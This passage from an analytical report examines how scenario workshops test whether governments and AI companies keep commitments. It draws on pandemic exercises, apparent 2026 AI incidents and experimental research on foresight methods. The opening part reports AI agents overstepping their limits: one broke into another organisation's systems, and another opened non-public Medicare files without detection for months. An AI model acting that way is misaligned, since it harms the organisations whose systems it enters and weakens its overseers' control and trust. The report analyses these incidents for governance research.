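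The pause counts as a kept commitment only if OpenAI had already adopted a rule requiring it to stop training after an event like the attack, such as an agent breaking into another organisation's systems. Otherwise, the pause is best classed as improvised. A rule that merely allowed a pause would have left the decision to whoever was in charge at the time. The order of events can't settle the question, because a company following a mandatory rule and a company deciding afresh would both have paused after the attack.

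The same applies to the shelved release. Giving up the expected revenue suggests that the company took the problem seriously, but a company can always decide not to release a product, and it can reverse that decision whenever it chooses. A pause under an existing rule would at least have a published condition for restarting that outsiders could check.

The second case concerns disclosure. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took one to three months to discover the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

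Whether OpenAI would have kept a promise to report such incidents depends on the deadline. It would have broken a promise to notify a government within 72 hours of discovery. It would have kept a promise to do so within 30 days only if it learned of the access on or after 11 August. Neither promise would have helped in June and July, when OpenAI did not yet know of the access. A workshop on such a promise should therefore test how quickly the company can detect an intrusion by its own agents, as well as how quickly it can report one.

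Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause, described in the previous section, resulted from competitive pressure rather than a sudden event. A workshop that tested the pledge only against a sudden disaster could easily have found it sound. A scenario in which rivals catch up a little each quarter would have been a better test.

### Held, bent, broken and improvised

We can sort the cases by what happened to the original commitment. A commitment held if the organisation did roughly what it had promised, bent if the organisation acted late or in a different way, and broke if the organisation didn't do what it had promised. An action was improvised if no earlier commitment required it.

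| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA's plan to keep working in a pandemic | Held | Staff moved to remote work, though early instructions were late or unclear |
| HHS's leadership of the US response | Bent | HHS led at first, then the vice president and FEMA took over |
| The UK board's work on the Cygnus lessons | Broken | It missed its deadline, and 14 lessons were incomplete in June 2020 |
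| The UK's 2011 pandemic strategy | Broken | The government virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived |
| The nationwide US emergency declaration | Improvised | No president had used the law this way before |
| Mass testing and tracing in the UK | Improvised | The government had no system to expand |
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved release | Improvised, unless an earlier rule required them | A decision to stop is not evidence of a promise to stop |
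| OpenAI's notice to Australia | Bent, if OpenAI had a duty to report promptly | The notice came, but at least ten days after discovery |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Broken, by withdrawal | Anthropic changed the policy under competitive pressure |

The labels describe only whether the organisation did what it had promised, and keeping a commitment can do harm. Abandoning the 2011 strategy may have been sensible, because it was designed for influenza and included little on preventing the disease from spreading. Similarly, FEMA might have run the US response better than HHS would have.

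The table also uses "broken" for two different events. The UK board failed to finish its work, whereas Anthropic openly cancelled its pledge. People who had relied on the pledge lost its protection but were notified, which rarely happens when a commitment fails in a crisis.

Two of the faults from Crimson Contagion match the vulnerable kinds of commitment described in the previous section, since HHS needed new money from Congress and lacked clear authority. This gives the classification some support, but the table can't confirm it because nobody drew the cases at random or decided in advance which ones would count.

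### Why these cases say little about workshops

The nine rows make the evidence look larger than it is, because six come from one pandemic in two countries and the other three from two companies in a single year. The failures within each group also influenced one another. For instance, Britain's lack of a testing system made it harder to use any strategy that depended on finding cases.

The cases are also included because they are well known. Governments hold inquiries after disasters, but few people investigate an agency that quietly kept its promises, so the cases may overstate how often commitments break. A mild crisis can mislead in the opposite direction. An official review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic called the British response "proportionate and effective", but warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Hallett thinks the experience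 gave the governments a false sense of security. Someone who had counted the commitments that held in 2009 would have been too optimistic about 2020.

Long lists of findings make matches likely as well. Crimson Contagion produced more than 30 findings and Cygnus produced 22 lessons, so some were almost bound to resemble what happened next, and people who know the outcome remember the ones that did. A fair comparison would also count the warnings that proved wrong, such as the doubts about a nationwide emergency declaration, and the failures that appear on neither list.

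No known exercise tested the same commitments as the AI cases, so there are no earlier judgments to compare with the outcomes. If OpenAI's staff had judged before July whether a promise to pause would hold, their answers could now be checked against what the company did. The events of 2026 can suggest scenarios for future workshops, but they can't show whether a workshop would have predicted them. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion also differ from these workshops because they were large emergency simulations in which participants didn't compare commitments in a gradual and a sudden future.

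Hallett believes the UK would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its exercises. The experience of South Korea and Taiwan makes this plausible. South Korea expanded its isolation beds and laboratory network after MERS, and Taiwan, which had been through the SARS epidemic, could also increase testing quickly. Both acted early to identify and isolate people exposed to COVID-19. But they had learned from real outbreaks on their own territory, so their success doesn't show what a government would have done after an exercise alone.

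## Do these workshops improve judgement or change decisions?

Suppose a ministry has promised to pay emergency benefits within 30 days of a wave of redundancies, and its officials spend a day testing the promise. They may think of a possible failure they had missed, become more realistic about how sure they should be, correctly predict how employers would behave, or rewrite the promise. One of these benefits doesn't guarantee another. For example, officials can discover that the payment system is too slow and still leave the plan unchanged.

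Researchers have tested few foresight methods for any of these effects. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, cite a count of 23 distinct ways to create scenarios and say that few have been tested for effectiveness. One reason is an old objection to experiments in management research. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how an organisation behaves. Derbyshire and colleagues agree that the world is complex and that a cause may operate only on some occasions, but they still think experiments are worthwhile, especially if researchers test the same idea with different people and tasks instead of only repeating one procedure exactly.

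### Wider thinking

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Some used a decision-support tool built around scenarios, and others used a version built around forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but this may be because both versions encouraged people to look at many options.

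The evidence from professionals is more encouraging but weaker. *How managers' perceptions about dynamic complexity change* (2023) reports on simulation workshops that researchers ran for senior managers from three large organisations, each facing a divisive strategic problem. The managers revised mistaken ideas about their problems, and the researchers attribute this to shock and surprise. These terms refer to the managers' reactions, not to a sudden event in a scenario. The study used interviews and similar qualitative methods and had no comparison group, so an ordinary meeting about the same problem might have been just as effective.

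Organisers can also unintentionally steer what participants imagine. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* summarises laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates first received real but one-sided views of the business environment. These views greatly changed how they saw the future and which scenarios they developed. Organisers who send out a background paper about runaway AI may therefore get scenarios about runaway AI and mistake them for the participants' independent judgement.

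### Confidence and bias

A person is well calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Measuring this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. The main experiments on scenarios measured confidence instead, and their results conflict.

In Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, with a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which means they had become less confident. In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

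Schoemaker's explanation is that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. People tend to overestimate how likely a detailed story is, even though each added detail makes it less probable. A vivid story about an extreme outcome can therefore persuade them to take seriously a possibility they had wrongly excluded. The same bias might also raise confidence if the story matches what people already expect, which would help to reconcile the two experiments. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the results may also differ because only the later experiment had a control group and because Schoemaker's students knew more about the subjects of their forecasts.

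Phadnis and colleagues tested professionals in three one-day workshops, using a format very similar to a policy stress test. The workshops were for American transport agencies that were planning investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Participants included company heads, transport executives and government planners, who all filled in a questionnaire some days beforehand. In the morning, groups of 10 to 15 people each assessed the investments in a single scenario. In the afternoon, they heard how the investments had fared in the other scenarios.

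At a state transport department, experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 55% of 343 judgements. The share of judgements opposing an investment rose from 20% to 27%, but the overall distribution of confidence was not significantly different. At an ocean port, experts changed 69% of 285 judgements, but average confidence moved only from 81.1% to 81.4%, since individual increases and decreases can offset each other in an average.

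The scenario affected how port experts changed their advice about real-world investments. When a group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes its members had made by the end of the morning favoured the investment. When the group had voted it wasteful, 69% of the changes went against it. A workshop that uses only a sudden-shock scenario could therefore push participants towards whatever suits a shock, however unlikely the shock is.

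Experts who began with the highest level of confidence changed a little over 36% of their judgements in both workshops, about half the rate of the other experts. Part of this gap exists because they were already at the top of the scale and could not become more certain. The workshops also had no control group, so some of the changes may only show that people answer the same questionnaire differently on different days.

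The best evidence on a specific bias comes from *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), which reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as "90% survive" instead of "10% die". It also improved students' ratings of their own decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but those ratings may reflect how much they liked the method.

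### Predicting what people will do

Many commitments depend on how others, such as a rival company or a trade union, react. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002), a researcher in New Zealand, tested whether role-play helps to predict such reactions, using six real disputes whose outcomes he knew. Forecasters read a description of each dispute and chose the most likely decision from a list. Some were university students using their own judgement, and 21 were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Other students played the parties in each dispute, and the decision they reached counted as their forecast.

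*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts. Five came from the first experiment, so the two columns below overlap.

| Method | Correct, five conflicts | Correct, eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Students' unaided judgement | 27% | 32% of 357 forecasts |
| Game theorists | 28% | 31% of 102 forecasts |
| Students' role-play | 61% | 62% of 105 forecasts |

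The students' unaided forecasts for the five conflicts were no better than chance, according to an article in Knowledge at Wharton by Green's collaborator Scott Armstrong. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds a cheaper method called structured analogies, in which forecasters systematically compare a conflict with similar past ones. Forecasts made this way were right 45% of the time.

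Critics questioned how Green had chosen the conflicts, and the choice matters with so few. Over the original six, the game theorists did better than the unaided students, but their lead almost disappears without the one conflict in which the parties didn't interact. The 105 role-plays cover only eight conflicts, so they don't amount to 105 independent tests. If a researcher picks conflicts because they ended surprisingly, forecasters who rely on common sense will look worse than they are.

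Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that the concerns did not undermine his conclusion that role-playing was preferable. Every method faced the same disputes, which supports his case, but a set of disputes can still favour one method. For instance, it would favour role-play if the surprises came from the way the parties provoked each other, because only role-play reproduces that. In *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), Armstrong argued that the biases in the design favoured game theory and that role-play's true advantage over it was probably larger. Testing the methods on disputes chosen by someone who didn't know the outcomes would answer the concerns better.

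*Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* offers some further support for role-play. Across five actual situations, 56% of 143 role-play predictions were right, compared with 16% of 172 predictions by unaided experts. The paper describes role-play as most effective when two conflicting parties respond to large changes. That fits a sudden-shock scenario involving, say, a regulator and a company. It fits RAND's games less well, because most of their players form a single committee and discuss what to recommend.

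Even in Green's experiments, a single role-play was wrong almost four times in ten. Organisers who want to know whether a company would keep its promise to delay a product should therefore run several small role-plays separately and compare the outcomes. Players should read their roles before the description of the situation. They needn't be executives, since expertise did not appear to affect accuracy in Green's thesis.

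### Choices made after using scenarios

The two groups in the fishery experiment explored the options similarly, but people in the scenario group more often picked strategies that performed well across the full range of uncertainty. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the scenario group paying more attention to the worst futures. This result is the best experimental support for the idea that scenarios lead people towards robust choices. It doesn't establish that those choices were better, because a strategy built around a forecast can do very well if the forecast is right.

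In the last workshop by Phadnis and colleagues, 27 experts at a federal agency chose investment strategies for 13 types of infrastructure. The options ranged from building specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside and deciding later. After the experts considered several scenarios, support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. The questionnaire stated how flexible each option was, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected. The statistical test also treated all 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13, so the evidence is weaker than 351 independent answers would be.

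Flexibility can strengthen or weaken a governance plan. An agency that keeps its money uncommitted can respond to more kinds of shock, but changing "we will notify" to "we may notify" removes the obligation to notify. Organisers who count revisions after a workshop should check whether a revised commitment is easier to keep only because it requires less.

*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a sudden shock. Players ran a simulated business for several rounds and had to abandon their old strategy at some point to succeed. Those who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. Imagining these futures helped less if a player had been very successful with the old strategy. Officials whose approach has worked for years may be similarly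 hard to persuade, as British planners were after the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009.

### Changed plans in real organisations

In a 2009 review of scenario planning in public policy, Volkery and Ribeiro found that the work was often ad hoc and mostly helped decisions indirectly. Scenarios might, for example, put a new item on a minister's agenda or give people a shared way of describing a problem. Either effect could matter a great deal, but it is hard to show that the scenarios caused it.

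More recent evidence comes mainly from companies. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) introduces four new articles on the method. For one, Wade and colleagues examined the public reports of 24 large Australian companies that used scenarios to assess climate risk. Many treated the work as a "box-ticking" exercise. Most gave little detail about how they had built their scenarios or used them in their strategy, and only some reported concrete changes in investment, business models or risk management. Public reports are an imperfect guide, since a company may keep a real change of plan secret or credit scenarios with a decision it had already made.

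Another of the articles describes NASA's Johnson Space Center, which runs much of the agency's human spaceflight. In 2005 its new director asked for a 20-year strategy. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre would become an "integrator" linking NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, based on the destinations NASA might fly to. Yet the centre later formed alliances with industry, appointed a chief technologist and adopted much of the vocabulary of the team's scenarios.

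According to the article, the scenario process started these changes. That is plausible, but commercial spaceflight also grew enormously over the same years, and the centre might have changed course without the scenarios. The lead researcher had worked inside NASA for more than 30 years, which gave access to discussions an outsider would have missed but also makes the account less independent. Chermack and colleagues, who are scenario-planning scholars, regard the method's advantages as proven, but these cases can't support so strong a claim.

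Organisers may be able to tell in advance whether a workshop could change anything. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful project with a failed one and concludes that interviewing participants beforehand can help show how receptive an organisation is. Warning signs include defending a failing strategy, postponing a hard choice and passing responsibility to someone else. The conclusion rests on two cases whose outcomes the researchers already knew, but the interviews take little time or money. If every official says that another department would have to make the change, the organisers should invite that department.

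### Satisfaction, learning and action in AI exercises

Suppose 20 officials take part in an exercise about an AI failure in hospitals, and 18 call it useful. They are satisfied, but may not have learned anything. If only six knew before the exercise who has the power to suspend a product, and 17 know a month later, they have learned something. The exercise leads to action only if someone changes the plan, for example by specifying when the regulator's 24-hour deadline begins.

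Organisers of AI exercises have mostly published participants' reactions and their own impressions. Partnership on AI and Fathom, for example, described the worries and questions that participants left with, but neither reported testing what participants knew before and after. Partnership on AI plans to produce recommendations from its workshop, but these will count as action only if a government or company adopts them.

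The clearest documented change of mind was among the senior facilitators of *Intelligence Rising*, who grew more willing to accept China winning the AI race. But they had watched dozens of games, whereas a typical player sees one, and their change of mind doesn't necessarily mean their judgement improved.

None of these accounts links a policy change to an exercise. The exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France would be a good place to look for such a link. Six months after each exercise, the organisers could ask whether anyone had supplied the missing legal power or contact list, and check the answer against a dated document. Outside AI, England's Environment Agency came close to documenting such an effect when it used its workshop to decide which statements of intent to put first, but nobody recorded what it would have chosen without the workshop.

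### Why the results conflict

According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that scenario planning counters bias is mixed. The choice of participants is part of the reason. Students in an experiment have no career stake in the existing plan, while officials may have written it. The resistance of confident experts and previously successful players suggests that experiments with students overstate how much a workshop will influence the people responsible for a policy.

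Researchers also measure results after very different intervals. Someone evaluating the NASA scenarios at the end of the 2006 retreat would have recorded a failure, but someone evaluating them many years later could call them a success. A longer wait gives ideas more time to spread, but it also gives other causes more time to affect the outcome. Most experiments cover a single session, whereas companies such as Shell use scenarios continually. Phadnis and colleagues warn that continual use may affect judgement differently.

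Finally, the experiments on confidence asked people different questions. Schoemaker's students gave ranges for business figures, Kuhn and Sniezek's students gave single forecasts about society, and the transport experts gave yes-or-no advice. A planner could become less sure how much freight a port will handle in 30 years and therefore surer that the port needs an extendable design.

None of these experiments compared a workshop that used only gradual scenarios with one that added a sudden shock. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning groups of officials to test the same plan, for the same length of time, against either two gradual scenarios or one gradual and one sudden scenario. Before and after the workshop, each official would privately record which commitments they thought would hold and how sure they were. Experts who didn't know which group had written each revised plan would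 then test the plans against a new gradual scenario and a new shock. A year later, the researchers would check which revisions the officials' organisations had adopted.

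## What can a workshop not establish?

Even if every group that tests the ministry's promise of emergency benefits within 30 days concludes that it would hold, the workshop can't establish how often the promise would fail in practice, or whether it would hold in events that nobody tested. The groups' agreement therefore wouldn't justify an announcement that the promise is safe.

### How likely is the scenario?

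A workshop gives no probability for its scenarios, though participants may leave with a misleading impression of one, because added detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. Say there is a 10% chance that a country's hospital network fails for a day before 2030, whatever the cause. If AI agents would be responsible for one such failure in five, the chance of a failure caused by an AI agent is 10% × 20%, or 2%. For any outcome B and cause A:

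P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B) ≤ P(B)

The conjunction fallacy is judging a detailed event to be more probable than the broader event that contains it. Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The first group's average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14%. The second group's was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though its event was narrower.

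None of the forecasters contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Similarly, workshop participants usually read the detailed story without seeing the broader event on its own.

The causal link between the details seems to account for much of the error, and a good scenario consists almost entirely of causal links. In another of the experiments, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% made the equivalent mistake.

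Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios bias people towards expecting a chain of likely steps over an outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. If a plan needs five steps to succeed and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have worked, the whole plan has only a 33% chance. A plan with 20 independent ways to fail, each with a 3% chance, has a 46% chance of failing, although no single failure makes a convincing story.

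Participants can avoid the basic error by first estimating the probability of the broad event and then the share of those cases that would follow the scenario. This keeps the estimates consistent with each other, but they could still all be wrong.

Forecasters with a record of accuracy are a better source of probabilities than a workshop. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining scenarios with conditional forecasts. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether a particular decision would change that chance. For the benefit promise, forecasters could estimate the chance that the ministry pays 90% of claims on time, first assuming that parliament funds a new payment system and then assuming that it doesn't. The difference is a rough guide to what the system would achieve. However,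 only the estimate whose condition comes true can be scored, and the difference may mislead if parliament is more likely to fund the system when it already expects trouble.

Sarma and colleagues propose building a record of forecasters' accuracy through tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. A common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, while one who gave it 20% scores 0.64. A single score means little, but a hundred can separate good forecasters from lucky ones. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a record on the arrival of AGI, and that someone who accurately predicts next year's benchmark scores may do poorly on more distant and vaguer questions.

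Sarma and colleagues also recommend tracking indicators such as the share of AI research that AI systems carry out and AI's measured effect on productivity. They advise against using these indicators as automatic triggers for a response, because it is hard to choose a threshold in advance and people dispute its significance once AI has crossed it. This objection is stronger for AI capabilities than for unemployment, which statisticians already measure by an agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues accept that labour policies can respond to observed economic effects, provided the government has built the means to respond beforehand. They also argue that annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly.

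The combination is a proposal, and the review doesn't test whether it leads to better decisions. Language models drafted most of the text, although the researchers say they checked every reference.

### How often would the commitment fail?

RAND's published sets include one of seven games and two of 26. RAND did not record how many commitments survived them, but the numbers are useful for showing how little even a perfect record would prove. If a commitment fails with probability p in each of n independent games, it survives all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at the 95% level, is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

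p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Games survived, with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |

A commitment that fails one time in five would still hold in seven straight games about 21% of the time, so seven successes are weak evidence of reliability. It takes 59 games without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, and even a 5% rate may be far too high for a promise to keep emergency calls working.

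Even these limits are too generous, because the games aren't independent. RAND's exercises, as Girven describes them, share one platform and one format. A mistake in the scenario can affect every run. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants in total, all about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. If the scenario gave the government an unrealistically good way to detect the virus, a commitment could survive all ten exercises for that reason alone.

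If every run of a scenario ended the same way, RAND's 26 games on loss of control, economic stability and social legitimacy would amount to five tests, because they used five scenarios, and the limit would rise from 11% to 45%. The seven games on societal warfare used one scenario, so they would amount to a single test, with a limit of 95%. But different players produce different results, so the correct limits are somewhere between the extremes, and nobody has measured where.

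Any failure rate estimated from a workshop would apply only to the scenario it tested. A promise might fail in 30% of severe cyber-attacks and 1% of ordinary power cuts, so its overall failure rate would depend on how often each occurs.

Counts are more useful for comparing commitments within the same games. If one commitment fails in six games out of seven and another in none, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the owners have good reason to look at the first commitment before the second. They still don't know how often either would fail in a real crisis.

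### Decisions without real costs

People's choices in a simulation are less reliable as evidence of what they would really do, because those choices have no real consequences. A player who agrees to delay an AI product by six months loses nothing when the game ends, while a real chief executive might lose a billion euros in sales and then her job. The lack of consequences does help people to explore ideas. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025), in a paper on narratives also called *Anticipating futures*, see it as an advantage and describe simulations as safe spaces where people can take risks in "consequence-free settings".

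Players may behave worse or better than the people they represent, and it isn't obvious which. They may start wars that no president would start, because nobody dies in a game. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least one team championed AI safety in almost every game of *Intelligence Rising*, which they suggest could reflect the players' own views or a cynical attempt to gain influence. Pausing AI development before AGI often prevented a catastrophe in the games, but they concede that such caution is perhaps less realistic. Players were also more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones, and the facilitators could not tell whether the more confident portrayals were more accurate.

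The best evidence that role-played decisions are somewhat informative, even without real consequences, comes from Green's experiments, in which role-plays predicted real decisions better than unaided judgement did. But those experiments concerned disputes between parties with known interests, not developments in AI that nobody has experienced.

Organisers could give players more realistic incentives, for example by paying them according to how well their company does. But this may not improve their reasoning, since Tversky and Kahneman found that people made conjunction errors even when they stood to win substantial sums.

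For some commitments, a practical test can replace the role-play. To check whether the benefit office could pay within 30 days, the ministry can send it 5,000 dummy claims and time how long it takes to process them. Such tests work for computers and procedures, but they can't show whether a company would decide to give up a year's revenue.

### How the designer can decide the result

If the benefit office needs 20 days of warning to keep its promise, the promise will fail in a workshop where the designer allows 10 days and hold in one where the designer allows 25. Both workshops would produce a result about the promise, but the results would differ only because the designers chose different warning times.

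Designers often have a purpose beyond testing plans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they made AI progress in *Intelligence Rising* faster than their own median estimates so players would conclude that progress might be faster than they expected. They later found the faster pace surprisingly close to reality. Even so, a player who left expecting rapid progress had mainly absorbed the designers' assumption.

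The same three people helped design the game, facilitated it and wrote the paper about it. They admit that they were "pushing narratives in particular directions", both openly and unintentionally. Facilitators had to decide on the spot what the players' more inventive actions led to and how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be, so the same decisions by players could have ended in success or disaster under a different facilitator.

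In RAND's exercises, by contrast, every scenario is both an acute crisis for American security and a signpost on the way to transformative AI, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Because the scenarios assume a crisis, players can disagree about how to respond but can't discover that the technology arrived without one.

Reporting a breakpoint solves much of this problem. "The promise fails with less than 20 days of warning" remains true whichever shock the designer prefers, and readers can decide how much warning they expect. Finding a breakpoint takes time because it requires several versions of the shock, and it works only for features that the organisers can vary by degrees. For other features, someone with no stake in the plan could draw the shocks by lot from a published list, though whoever wrote the list would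 still have some influence over which shocks are tested.

### Who takes part, and what goes on record

Organisers mostly invite people they know, and those who accept are usually already interested in the subject. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited groups by word of mouth, and five of their 43 games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. At least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their knowledge made the moves more realistic. But people who choose a career in AI risk may also be quicker to expect a catastrophe, so they may raise different dangers than a group of hospital managers or tax officials would.

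Group pressure can make the participants' agreement look stronger than it is. If five officials each have a 70% chance of judging a commitment correctly and they judge it independently, their majority vote will be right about 84% of the time. If the director speaks first and the other four follow her, the group will be right only 70% of the time, yet the notes will record a unanimous verdict. DPMC names confirmation bias as a limitation of the method, and the director may also have read the scenario in a way that suits a policy she already favours.

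Private answers written before the discussion would reveal the pressure, but outsiders can't check them if the organisers keep the records confidential. An independent auditor could read the notes under the same confidentiality rules and confirm that the published summary matches them.

Some workshops leave few records to audit. Facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* completed a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. They wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games, but for many of the others they had to rely on memory.

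Selection bias does less harm when a workshop aims to find faults in a plan. One payments engineer is enough to establish that a computer system needs six months to add a new benefit, a fault that a representative sample of the population would probably miss. The bias matters much more when organisers report what "participants concluded" as evidence of what governments or the public would want.

### Shocks that nobody tested

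A workshop cannot show that a commitment will survive shocks that participants did not test. A commitment that survives a cyber-attack, a market crash and a change of government may still fail in a drought. Townend and colleagues observe that formal methods often miss key events, including financial crashes and pandemics. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* built their game around large companies and included start-ups only as outside shocks. They later acknowledged that small start-ups had produced much of the most innovative AI.

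Testing a plan against more shocks helps, but the number of untested combinations grows faster than the number of shocks tested. Ten shocks can form 45 pairs, and a ministry that could cope with any one of the ten shocks might not cope with two at once.

Organisers can partly get around this by testing a plan against the losses a shock could cause, whatever the shock is. The ministry could ask whether it would still pay benefits if it lost half its staff, its main computer system or the minister who signs the orders. A pandemic, a strike or an event nobody has thought of could cause any of these losses. That is why Crimson Contagion's findings on leadership and funding still applied when a different virus arrived. But such a test assumes the promise would still be worth keeping. If a shock made money nearly worthless, the ministry could pay every claim on time and still help almost no one.

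### What a single failure can show

These limits weaken a claim that a plan works much more than a finding that it can fail, because one plausible way for a plan to fail is enough to show a gap. Shamir and colleagues report that governments in the European exercises depended on whatever information the AI developer chose to share. If a response plan relies on information the government has no right to demand, the problem is clear without a failure rate, and a lawyer can check after the workshop whether the law grants that right.

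The strongest findings are those that someone can verify outside the workshop. A finding that a player representing China would have rejected an agreement is much harder to verify, so it is better treated as a question for people who study the Chinese government.

The failure also has to be plausible. A designer can break any plan by adding enough disasters, so the path to failure should have few steps, and someone who did not help write the scenario should judge each step possible.

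A workshop that finds a gap in a plan cannot establish how much the gap matters. If a commitment fails in one of seven independent games, a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.4% to 58%. The value of closing the gap also depends on how likely a crisis is, and a workshop could find the same gap whether a crisis was likely or not. Suppose a missing legal power would cost a country €50 million in a crisis, and creating and maintaining the power costs €200,000 a year. If the annual chance of such a crisis is 2%, the gap costs an average of €1 million a year and is well worth closing. If the chance is 0.1%, the average cost is €50,000 a year, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

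### Practices that strengthen the conclusions

Before the workshop, organisers and participants should write down which commitments they expect to fail and why. Otherwise almost any failure can seem to confirm what someone already believed. The predictions also help show whether the workshop added anything. If everyone predicted the same three failures and those were the three it found, the workshop may have been unnecessary. If only the organisers predicted all of them, they may have written the failures into the scenario.

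Organisers can attribute a failure to a shock only if several comparison groups, with a similar mix of professions and seniority, test the same plan without the shock. With three groups randomly assigned to each condition, the clearest possible result is that the commitment fails in all three groups that face the shock and in none of the others. Even if the shock made no difference, three failures among the six groups would fall in this pattern by chance one time in 20. With four groups in each condition and four failures, this falls to one time in 70.

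At least two people who didn't run the workshop should decide independently, from the transcripts, whether each commitment held. Ideally, they wouldn't know which result the organisers hoped for. Their rate of agreement can be misleading when most commitments survive, because they may still disagree about the failures, which the workshop was meant to find. For example, if two coders each mark 18 of 20 commitments as kept, they can agree on 18 of the 20 overall but on only one of the three that either of them marked as failed.

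Repeating a workshop is most valuable when a different team does it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call for other teams to develop and run games on AI futures so that researchers can compare the lessons. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to replicate influential forecasting models and look for scenarios in which the models fail. If a new team runs the old scenario and gets a different result, the facilitation may have affected the outcome. If the team writes its own scenario about the same commitment and finds the same failure, the original designers' choices are less likely to have caused it.

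Other teams can do this only if the organisers publish their materials, including the scenario, the injects, the exact wording of the commitments and the rules by which facilitators decided what happened. But future participants can then read the scenario and prepare their answers. Developers of AI benchmarks have a similar problem when test questions end up in a model's training data, and one remedy Sarma and colleagues recommend is to keep some questions back under strict access controls. Workshop organisers could likewise publish each scenario after its last use and keep an unused one in reserve.
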